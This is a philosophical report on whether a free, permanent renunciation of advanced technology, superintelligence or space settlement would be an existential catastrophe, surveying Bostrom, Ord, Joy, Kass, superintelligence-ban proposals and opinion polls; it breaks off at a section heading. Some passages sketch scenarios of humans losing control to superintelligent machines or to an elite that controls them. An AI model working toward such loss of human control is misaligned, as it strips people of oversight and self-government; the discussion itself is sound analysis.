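# Would Permanently Giving Up Advanced Technology or Space Settlement Be an Existential Catastrophe?

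## What the question means

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Extinction is the standard example, and a permanent worldwide collapse of civilization is another. Some theorists of existential risk hold that a free and permanent decision to do without transformative technology, artificial intelligence or space settlement could also be one, even if no disaster occurred. Others reply that a just and contented civilization on Earth is not a catastrophe, and that only someone who already thinks expansion is good would call it one.

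Suppose that people live well on Earth for the next billion years, about as long as the planet may stay habitable before the brightening sun overheats it. They have peace, enough to eat, friendship, art and as much learning as they want. They never go further, and in the end the sun kills them. Has this civilization suffered a catastrophe? Nobody in it would have said so, but the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to hesitate in the opening pages of *The Precipice* (2020). He writes that if humanity learned to reach out into the cosmos, it could have trillions of years and billions of worlds to explore, and that by this measure present-day humanity is in its earliest infancy. On this view, the civilization that stayed on Earth missed most of its possible future. The answer depends largely on the word "catastrophe", which has a technical meaning in this literature.

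### How Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he replaced his original categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, proposed a definition based on expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Ord's 2020 book returned to potential and divided existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the rival definitions and asked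 whether loss of potential or loss of expected value works better. Definitions based on potential are still in use. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts a permanent loss as existential when it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential.

One of the "crunches" Bostrom described in 2002 is a civilization that permanently stops advancing. In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity never becomes "posthuman", meaning that it never gains capacities far beyond those of present people. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world. If its government could use advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent insurrection, it might keep humanity below the posthuman level permanently. He gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a fictional example. He thought other static social arrangements might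 have the same effect without a world government, and noted that progress has stood still or gone backwards in many places in the past. He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang. The people in this scenario live under a regime they cannot overthrow, so we can conclude little from it about people who choose to stop.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) replaced the notion of posthumanity with technological maturity, which means reaching capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could presumably settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, and build artificial minds, including superintelligent ones. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches this level. It has three subclasses. In unrecovered collapse, people lose much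 of their present capability and never regain it. In recurrent collapse, they repeatedly rebuild and collapse again. In plateauing, progress flattens out far below maturity, though perhaps somewhat above the present level, and this can happen without a collapse.

Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation by "purely descriptive criteria", whereas his other two classes of existential catastrophe require a value judgment. So if a contented civilization stays far below technological maturity forever, that counts as an existential catastrophe regardless of how well its people live. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, which makes the classification less damning but also leaves open how much it matters.

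Ord reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In his account, we lose our potential when we get locked into a bad set of futures. One such future is an unrecoverable dystopia, a world with civilization intact but fixed in a terrible form, "with little or no value". According to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, which persists because people cannot coordinate to leave it. Some people want an enforced dystopia, like the familiar one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most people want a desired dystopia, but it falls far short of what was possible.

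In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird quotes several of Ord's examples of desired dystopia, including worlds that forever fail to recognise some key injustice, worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. An outsider could point to a mistake in each of these. Ord also has an example much closer to the billion good years. He argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization, then anything that simply locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. One of his examples is "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". He grants that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it is far short of the best, but he compares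 it to parents choosing not to educate their child. There is no immediate suffering, yet the choice may have fixed a catastrophic future for the child.

The comparison with an uneducated child fits the descendants of a generation that gives up further progress better than it fits that generation itself. The descendants, like the child, have no say in the decision, while the generation that gives up progress chooses for itself. The child also grows up among people who can do what he or she cannot, whereas no one in that generation will live beside luckier people. The analogy is therefore mostly relevant to what one generation may do to the next, and only weakly relevant to whether a life without further progress is a poor one.

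The phrase "little or no value" also fits awkwardly with a civilization in which billions of people flourish, unless value is measured against what was possible rather than from zero. The EA Forum entry uses this relative measure and defines a dystopia as a civilization devoid of *most* value. Its example is a world where everyone permanently enjoys the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Under classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness minus suffering, that world may count as a dystopia because most of the value it could have had never came about. Few people would use the word that way in conversation.

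### Potential

Both philosophers define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, meaning the futures humanity could still bring about and the value in them. Ord deliberately does not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. He also leaves the threshold vague, though he insists that an existential catastrophe must destroy more than half of our potential and leave only a small remnant. Aird would tighten the wording to "the vast majority" of potential, and classes smaller permanent losses as non-existential changes of trajectory, which may still matter a great deal. So if humanity permanently lost a third of its potential by giving up one technology, that could be a grave mistake, but it would not be an existential catastrophe under either definition.

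The potential in question extends beyond *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and he suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of the environment or of other animals.

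A harder ambiguity is whether never using potential counts as losing it. Bostrom's general definition in 2013 speaks of "the permanent and drastic destruction" of potential, but his definition of permanent stagnation requires only that humanity *never reaches* maturity. A civilization that could resume progress in any century but never does has permanently stagnated under the second definition, even though it may have kept the potential that the first is concerned with. Haydn Belfield relies on this distinction in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*. Ord and others have proposed a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, having made itself safe, thinks carefully about its future before doing anything drastic. Belfield writes that if people decided after such a reflection never to become posthuman and never to leave Earth, longtermists (those who give great moral weight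 to the far future) would not necessarily think potential had been destroyed, and could see the decision as one way of using it.

Defining catastrophe by expected value raises another difficulty, because an event could then qualify without changing the likeliest future. Suppose humanity has only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but that chance carries most of the expected value of the future. An event that removed the chance would be an existential catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one participant doubted that the word "catastrophe" suits such an event. Another replied that this is exactly the kind of case Bostrom has in mind, and that people normally want the term to cover getting stuck on a path that stops further progress, even one with good lives for billions. That reply states the disputed classification about as plainly as anything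 in the literature, but it reports how a group of theorists wants to use the term and gives no independent reason for others to do the same.

### Relinquishment and things that resemble it

Relinquishment means deliberately choosing not to develop or use a technology, or not to settle space, despite being able to. It may be selective, when people give up particular dangerous technologies while the rest advance, or broad, when they give up whole fields or technological progress in general. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who described relinquishment in the selective sense, as a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". The same essay distinguishes relinquishing a technology from significantly delaying it, which people often confuse.

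A delay of this sort is a pause, a halt meant to end after a set time or when stated conditions are met. Bostrom thinks even a very long pause would sacrifice little. He calls a delay of several million years "brief" because a civilization would need billions of years anyway to reach even one per cent of the resources it could eventually command. A long pause matters more to someone who gives special weight to people now alive. Bostrom observed in 2002 that a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk if "desirable" means desirable for present people, since almost all of them would be dead by then. He did not settle whether the word should be read that way.

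The line between a pause and a permanent relinquishment is not always sharp. In *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI, at least for now and perhaps ever. That choice would be a relinquishment if it were permanent, which it would be in practice if nobody could ever meet the conditions for ending it.

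Collapse differs from relinquishment because it takes away the ability to use advanced technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, and separates how long the decline lasts from whether people can recover. Societies might be much reduced for centuries and still rebuild. A people that relinquishes technology starts with its abilities intact, but over generations it may lose them without anyone having decided it. Skills die with the people who have them, and Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a civilization that has used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals may find rebuilding harder than developing the first time.

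Sometimes progress stops because of natural limits. Bostrom's 2002 list of "crunches" included "technological arrest", in which the transition is too difficult for humanity ever to complete. More recently, *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a "Stagnation" world where bottlenecks outnumber innovations as the world grows more complex, so the rapid progress of recent centuries levels off. Nobody in such a world has given anything up, and it may not have lost anything either. Relinquishment involves a loss only if more was possible, and if maturity is the highest level that anyone could feasibly achieve, a civilization that has reached that limit is mature even if its technology is modest.

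Under an imposed ban, advanced technology or space settlement remains possible, but most people have no say in whether to pursue it. Bostrom's religious or ecological world government would impose such a ban, as would the stable global regime that blocks technological change in his 2013 scenario for plateauing. Many people would call these worlds catastrophes because of the surveillance and coercion alone, so they are poor tests of whether stopping is itself catastrophic.

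Relinquishment must also be universal to threaten humanity's potential. A monastery that gives up electricity does not limit humanity's options, and the same may be true of a whole planet if other people have left it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of ten scenarios for Earth's future, describes such a case in "Out of Eden", where opponents of technology restore Earth to a pristine state under limits they set for themselves, while its proponents spread through orbital and deep space. The people on Earth have relinquished a great deal, but humanity as a whole has kept nearly all its options.

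### Four test civilizations

Four imagined civilizations illustrate the different things that people might give up. In each, nobody oppresses or exploits anybody else, people are content with their lives, and they chose freely and with a fair understanding of the alternatives.

- The farming civilization gives up industry. It lives from agriculture and handicraft, and keeps writing, scholarship and the arts.
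- The 2010 civilization keeps roughly the technology of 2010.
- The no-superintelligence civilization advances in everything else, space travel and settlement included, but never builds a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- The Earth-only civilization may develop any technology whatever, superintelligence included, but never settles beyond Earth.

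The stipulations are generous, especially to the farming civilization, since it is doubtful that people without modern medicine could be content when so many of their children die. The stipulations are meant to remove every other objection, so that anything that still seems wrong must come from giving up advanced technology or space settlement.

Some people ask why humanity cannot simply accept the human condition as it stood in 2010, before smarter-than-human machines seemed a realistic prospect. In the world they imagine, humans remain the dominant intelligent species on Earth for ten thousand years or more. Nobody builds general AI, and narrow AI stays about where it is. Nobody uploads a mind to a computer or extends life much beyond what ordinary medicine allows, so every person is born, ages and dies within about a century. They argue that the surest protection against a hostile AI is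 never to invent one, and that a sustainable life on Earth would be inferior only to someone who values lives by their number. The usual reply is that such a world need not be terrible, but a world with further technology could be far better. Another reply is that the civilization of 2010 was never stable, and that nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources would sooner or later bring it down.

Bostrom's 2013 scheme does not put all four in the same category. The 2010 civilization is a clear case of plateauing. The farming civilization also stagnates permanently, but it fits the subclasses badly because it is well below the present level, as after an unrecovered collapse, yet its people gave up their machines on purpose. The Earth-only civilization may not be stagnant. Bostrom explains in a note that a mature civilization does not need to use its capabilities, only to be able to develop and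 deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. A people who could settle the galaxy but prefer to stay at home may therefore be technologically mature. To call their choice an existential catastrophe, we would have to classify it as flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly realizes only a small part of the possible value. Bostrom acknowledges that this is a value judgment.

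Whether the civilization without superintelligence has plateaued depends on how thoroughly it has renounced the technology. Bostrom expects a mature civilization to be capable of creating superintelligent minds. This civilization would seem to qualify as mature if its engineers could build one soon after people changed their minds, but it would not if it had also given up the research needed to do so.

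### The argument in premises

The case for counting a free renunciation as an existential catastrophe has this form:

1. The relinquishment is permanent.
2. It forfeits most of what humanity could have achieved.
3. A permanent forfeit of that size is an existential catastrophe, even if the people concerned wanted it.
4. Therefore the relinquishment is an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so an opponent has to reject at least one of them. Actual proposals to give something up often satisfy the first two premises only partly. The next three sections describe these proposals, starting with dangerous technologies and superintelligence, then economic growth and industry, and then the settlement of space.

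Premise 1 can mean that people never reverse the decision, or that they cannot. Only the second, stronger meaning clearly amounts to a lock-in, a state of the world that people can hardly ever change once they reach it. The weaker meaning fits a civilization that renews its choice in every generation and could always choose otherwise. The premise is a particular problem for the Earth-only civilization, because the ready ability that makes that civilization technologically mature is an ability to change course. The section "Permanence, free choice and open options" examines this premise.

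Two independent arguments support Premise 2. The first is that a larger or more advanced civilization might create much more value, an astronomical amount by Bostrom's estimates. "How much value would be lost" covers how far this result holds under other moral theories. The second is that a civilization without advanced technology may be unable to stop an asteroid or pandemic from destroying it, and would then lose even the billion years on Earth that its founders hoped for. This possibility, covered in "Whether a civilization that stopped would survive", should trouble even people who have no interest in settling the galaxy.

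Bostrom's 2013 criteria make premise 3 a matter of definition for the farming and 2010 civilizations. On Ord's account, it is a judgment about which futures are bad enough to count as a loss of potential. Belfield's remark about spending potential offers one way to deny the premise, at least when the choice comes after long reflection. Another is to object that the premise presents a taste for growth as a neutral classification. This report examines the premise's reference to free choice together with permanence, and discusses the objection in "The charge that the classification expresses expansionist values".

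## Proposals to give up dangerous technologies and superintelligence

Most people who have proposed giving up a powerful technology feared a disaster within decades. A smaller group objected to what people would become if the technology worked as intended. Hardly any of them were thinking about a contented civilization a billion years from now. The motive affects how long a renunciation would last, because a ban meant to prevent accidents loses its purpose once engineers can rule them out, whereas a ban meant to protect human nature has no such end point.

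### Joy's argument

Much of the later debate goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a magazine essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines.

His argument starts from self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an organism or machine that copies itself can become many. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where he knew that runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or a network, but he thought it could do far more damage in the physical world. Genetic engineering might let an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory release a new plague. On nanotechnology, he cited the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that artificial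 "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an accident known as "gray goo". Joy also thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and that they would soon make improved copies of themselves.

He then argued that almost anyone could obtain these powers. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes used to need large-scale work. The new technologies would need neither big facilities nor scarce materials, so a small group, or one person, could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

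Joy saw no reliable defence. Some people might escape into space, but the danger could follow them, and most people would stay behind. Drexler had suggested a shield of nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. He expected shields against engineered organisms and robots to come too late and to be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop.

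Governments can guard uranium, which has to be mined and refined, but anybody can copy an idea, and nobody can take it back. Joy therefore concluded that humanity has to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought this sacrifice was bearable because people's material needs have a limit and near-immortality is not the only utopia worth wanting. He weighed it against the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity runs at least a 30 per cent risk of extinction.

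Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, followed by the treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. In his account, the United States realized that these weapons take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so it would be safer without them. The precedent supports less than he wanted. Governments gave up one use of microbiology, and a use with little commercial value, while the underlying science went on growing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy himself pointed out that the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, so that inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, at some cost to privacy. (The section "Permanence, free choice and open options" asks whether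 a lasting ban would need a police state.)

Joy described his proposal as selective, and he did not object to a crop such as vitamin-enriched rice if its developers took proper care. But he was asking humanity to give up much of what Bostrom means by technological maturity, since a mature civilization's space probes, redesigned bodies and artificial minds all depend on fields that Joy wanted to restrict. He also named no date or discovery that would allow the research to resume. If the whole world followed his advice forever, humanity would probably plateau in Bostrom's sense, however much its ordinary medicine and engineering improved.

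### Kurzweil's and More's replies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in 1998 had prompted the essay, agreed with him about most of the dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible, and giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was not much better. He supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which engineers renounce particular designs. For instance, Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists never build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment. Another scheme, Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", would require a replicating machine to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, which could withhold them. This safeguard is impossible in ordinary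 biology because living cells carry their own instructions.

Kurzweil rejected anything broader for several reasons. Nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many projects pursue for different purposes, so there is no single programme to cancel. People with cancer would lose treatments they might otherwise have had. Research would also continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. Kurzweil (2003) put the first point more strongly in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, and that this would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

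Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. They are self-replicating and destructive, but he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and answered that society would respond to a lethal threat with far more energy. However, his own testimony weakens the comparison. He told the committee that software defenders work almost without regulation, while the developers of medical defences must follow rules that slow every step and cannot test a defence against a biological weapon on human subjects. He also did not discuss that programmers could fail many times and repair the damage as they learned to contain computer viruses, while a civilization may not get a second attempt against a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

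Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, added that a broad ban would prevent the development of defences as well as weapons. If gray goo ever becomes possible, so will "police" nanobots that fight it, provided research has continued.

The philosopher Max More was harsher about Joy. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, a group that favours using technology to overcome human limits, he called relinquishment unworkable and ethically appalling. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to forgo technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. More doubted that even Kurzweil's fine-grained version would restrain careless or hostile developers, and argued that if only responsible people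 held back, they would disarm themselves.

More's ethical objection begins with a comparison to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may gain everything. He thought Joy had biased the argument in the same way, by treating relinquishment as a small sacrifice. He argued that billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and that ageing kills people one at a time in a "serial extinction" that nobody protests against. He added that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's chances of survival, it would not necessarily be right, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits more than safety.

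Most of these objections are about whether a ban would work, so they do not apply to the four test civilizations, whose people have agreed and kept to their agreement. The forgone cures still count against these civilizations, as does More's claim that survival is not enough. Almost everyone would recognize the forgone cures as a loss. More's preference for challenge over stability is much more controversial, and he acknowledged that he and Joy probably differed in their basic values as well as about the facts.

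### Refusing to remake human nature

Some critics would object to certain technologies even if they were perfectly safe. The environmental writer Bill McKibben made this case in *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003). Publishers Weekly quotes him calling on people to proclaim the present world "good enough". According to a critical review in Leonardo Digital Reviews, he accepts gene therapies that affect only the patient but rejects germline engineering, which changes the genes a person passes on to descendants. He would also refuse the more dangerous kinds of robotics and nanotechnology.

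McKibben's main argument against germline engineering, in *Enough*, concerns the child. He imagines a girl of sixteen who feels happy without knowing why. She may be falling in love for the first time, or an artificial chromosome that her parents bought may be producing extra serotonin. She cannot tell which, and if her parents also paid for higher intelligence, she cannot even be sure that her doubts are her own. As Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003) points out, McKibben also turns around the libertarian argument that parents should be free to choose genetic enhancement. He answers that their choice takes away the freedom of the child and of all the child's descendants.

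One difficulty with McKibben's argument is that nobody chooses their genes. A girl with an ordinary genome may also owe her good mood to an inherited tendency, and she does not usually conclude that her happiness is not her own. In McKibben's case, another person intended the result. That may well be a reason for her to resent her parents, but it is less clear that it makes her life less meaningful. The Leonardo reviewer similarly found no convincing evidence that life would hold fewer surprises for engineered people. Salon's reviewer doubted McKibben's separate claim that no obvious line divides repair from improvement, and pointed out that societies draw and enforce comparable lines in abortion law.

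The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002) argued in *Our Posthuman Future* that equal rights rest on human beings being much alike. Thomas Jefferson had written that nature did not create some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama warned that genetic enhancement could create such a division, because the rich would have it first and could turn their social advantages into genetic ones for their children. But people already differ widely in talent and health without forfeiting equal rights, so the argument must also assume that engineered differences would be much larger, or that enhanced people would stop regarding others as their equals.

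In a passage from his book posted on a religious website, Fukuyama (2002) called dangers like those Joy described the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious, and people take precautions against machines that might kill them. He thought biotechnology more often offers benefits with hidden harms, such as a longer life with reduced mental capacity, or relief from depression with a loss of creativity. He wanted regulators to steer research towards therapy and away from redesigning the species. Unlike Joy, he considered it neither possible nor desirable to stop the accumulation of scientific knowledge.

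The physician and philosopher Leon Kass, then chairman of the US President's Council on Bioethics, went furthest in separating the question from danger. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) went through the usual objections to enhancement, that it is unsafe, unfair or coercive, and found that none explained his unease. "The big issues have nothing to do with safety," he wrote. If a woman told him she loved him only because she had taken a drug that imitates the feeling of being in love, it would matter to him even if the drug were harmless and everyone could afford it.

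Kass traced the problem to how such interventions work. A person who gradually becomes braver by facing frightening things can see how the effort produced the courage. A pill produces its effect without the person doing or understanding anything, so the change is not really that person's achievement. Kass did not object, however, to a drug that steadies a surgeon's hand, since it does not supply the surgeon's skill. He also thought the distinction between therapy and enhancement, on which Fukuyama relied, was too vague to settle moral questions. He proposed asking instead whether something in human nature as we find it, such as the human life cycle or the way people strive and love, is good in itself and therefore worth protecting. He did not claim to have proved that it is, and said he aimed only to open the questions.

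A renunciation on these grounds could easily last forever, because no safety test would give its supporters a reason to end it. These critics therefore disagree with Bostrom, who suspects that such a permanent refusal would be an existential catastrophe. But they want to give up much less than Joy did. A world that followed Fukuyama could cure diseases, build computers and settle other planets with unmodified people. It might even build artificial minds, which Bostrom would count as part of "humanity" in his broad sense. Most of the potential he cares about could then survive a strict ban on genetic enhancement. Some sympathetic readers thought McKibben went too far. The blog post *Not Enough (Yet)* accepts much of what he says about being human and finds the posthumanists' hopes unattractive, but disagrees with his claim that people no longer need better science and technology.

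### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Molecular assemblers, which Joy expected by about 2020, still do not exist. AI has come much closer to his timetable, and by 2025 most arguments about relinquishment concerned superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organized the best-known proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force at least until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Within weeks, the Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, and called the proposal a moratorium. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also read it as temporary, titling his commentary *New Statement Calls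 For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The proposal nevertheless goes further than the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The 2025 statement has no time limit and does not say who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented. Both conditions must be met before the ban can be lifted, but the statement does not promise that it will be lifted once they are. The proposal is therefore best described as an open-ended ban that its authors expect could end. The requirement of public consent is particularly important because it could keep the ban in force indefinitely, even if scientists one day agreed that superintelligence would be safe. If a contented public still did not want superintelligence, humanity would become the no-superintelligence civilization without anyone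 having proposed a permanent ban.

People signed for different reasons. A signatory who wrote *The perpetual technological cage* argued that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. A fair agreement could in principle remove that objection. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence a "frontier too far", which sounds more like a reason never to build it.

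Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for a stricter halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they contend that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international agreement to stop its development. MIRI researchers published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. They said it was meant to prevent superintelligence from being created *prematurely*, and to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using present AI applications that are safe. This too is an open-ended ban with a demanding condition for ending it.

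MIRI's leaders are among the firmest opponents of building superintelligence now, but they have not wanted the ban to be permanent. In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote that its leaders thought it would be the worst catastrophe in history if humanity never built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, 2023). He added that humanity would lose nearly all of the future's value.

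### "Never" and "not yet" in opinion polls

The public is more willing to do without superintelligence altogether. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Only 5 per cent supported the current fast, unregulated development, while 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe and controllable.

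That figure combines two different opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Nearly half of the people counted in the figure therefore did not choose the option of waiting for proof. Some of them may have doubted that any proof would be trustworthy, and others may not want superintelligence at all. The question does not separate the two groups.

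In its longer analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that majorities of these respondents found the possible benefits a good reason to develop advanced AI and the risks a good reason not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to give weight to the risks. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published these results, and a single American survey is weak evidence of what the world would accept. Still, people other than philosophers evidently consider the idea of a permanent ban.

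### The case for never building it

Few writers have argued at length for never developing a technology, and even Aguirre left open whether to stop for now or for good. The most complete case is still Joy's essay. It quotes a long passage that disturbed Joy before he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it. Joy considered Kaczynski's murders criminally insane but thought the passage's reasoning deserved an answer.

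If machines could do everything better than people, people might let them make more and more decisions, without any machine having to rebel. Society could then grow so complicated that only machines could run it, and turning them off would amount to suicide. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control. It would no longer need anyone else's labour, so everyone else would depend on its goodwill. A cruel elite might exterminate them. A kind one would look after them, give them hobbies and treat their discontent as an illness, so they might be happy but would live like domestic animals.

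If this reasoning is right, it is a problem for the 2025 statement as well as for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Proof that a superintelligence can be controlled would rule out the first future but not the second, in which control causes the trouble. Someone who fears both futures would have no reason to lift the ban when scientists declared the technology safe.

Uncertainty about any such declaration is another reason to refuse. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the magazine UnHerd, Bostrom explained that a method for steering AI would have to keep working after the system became too intelligent for people to understand, and that people might have to get it right on the first try. An advocate of "never" can argue that no amount of testing on weaker systems would settle whether such a method works on a stronger one, and that less general AI may provide many of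 the benefits of superintelligence. The 2025 statement says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, and it does not call for giving them up.

The argument from uncertainty supports a very long wait more clearly than a permanent ban. Justifying a permanent ban would require knowing that people will still be unable to judge the risk in a thousand or a million years, which is a bold prediction about future science. The fear of a ruling elite is harder to dismiss. Better institutions might share control of the machines widely, but that would not prevent people from becoming dependent on them. Max More suggested that people could instead absorb the new intelligence into their own bodies and organizations, so that no separate class of machines is left to displace them. But this would require the kind of change in human nature that Kass and McKibben wanted to prevent. Someone who shares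 both Joy's fear of dependence and Kass's attachment to human nature as it is therefore has a consistent reason to refuse superintelligence permanently, although that reason does not show how much humanity would lose by refusing.

### Bostrom's worry about overshooting

Bostrom told Read that it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI, because he thinks all paths to really great futures eventually lead through superintelligence. He had begun to worry that growing alarm about AI might go too far. If the subject became so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, people might drift into a "permafrost", a permanent ban. He considered this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time. He also doubted that civilization would survive a thousand-year wait (see "Whether a civilization that stopped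 would survive").

In 2025 he stated the point in the vocabulary of existential risk, saying that forever failing to develop superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe. This appears stricter than his definitions of 2013, since a people who could build a superintelligence quickly, but never chose to, might count as technologically mature and still fail the test he set in 2025. (His 2026 paper on the best time to build it belongs to "How much value would be lost".)

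Bensinger agreed that humanity might overshoot but thought it much more likely to do too little. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity never builds AGI at between 1 and 10 per cent. He agreed that never building it would be tragic, but far less so than everyone dying. If he had to choose between building AGI and never building it, he would accept a risk of extinction of more than 2 per cent, but far less than 50, to build it.

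These thresholds indicate roughly how much a person thinks would be lost without superintelligence. Suppose a future with a successful superintelligence has value 1, extinction has value 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds one has value *s*. If building it leads to extinction with probability *p*, its expected value is 1 − *p*, so building is better than never building only when *p* is less than 1 − *s*. If Mowshowitz chooses by expected value, his answer implies that *s* is less than 0.98 but well above 0.5. On that estimate, humanity would keep more than half of the value without superintelligence. Ord's standard is that an existential catastrophe must destroy more than half of our potential, so the permanent ban would be a tragedy but not an existential catastrophe.

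Bensinger says that "never" would forfeit nearly all of the future's value, which implies that *s* is close to zero. On the same assumptions, someone who believes this should prefer even a very dangerous attempt to a permanent ban. They could still consistently campaign to stop AI today, because that choice is between building it now and building it later, when *p* may be smaller. Mowshowitz's lower threshold might also come from a dislike of gambling with the lives of people already alive, in which case it would be weaker evidence of how he values a future without AGI.

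When Joy wrote about intelligent robots, nobody had them yet. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, so giving up AI entirely would mean withdrawing systems they rely on as well as forgoing future ones. The 2010 civilization would have to do this, while the no-superintelligence civilization could keep its current systems and would only have to agree on where to stop. However, each improvement to a familiar product would bring it closer to that limit.

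## Degrowth, deep ecology and the case for limits

Environmental critics of economic growth worry more about how much energy and material people use than about particular inventions. So what they would give up is less clear than what a ban on superintelligence would rule out. They may want less technology, different technology, or a permanent limit on what humanity can do. Only a permanent limit could amount to permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense.

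### What degrowth would limit

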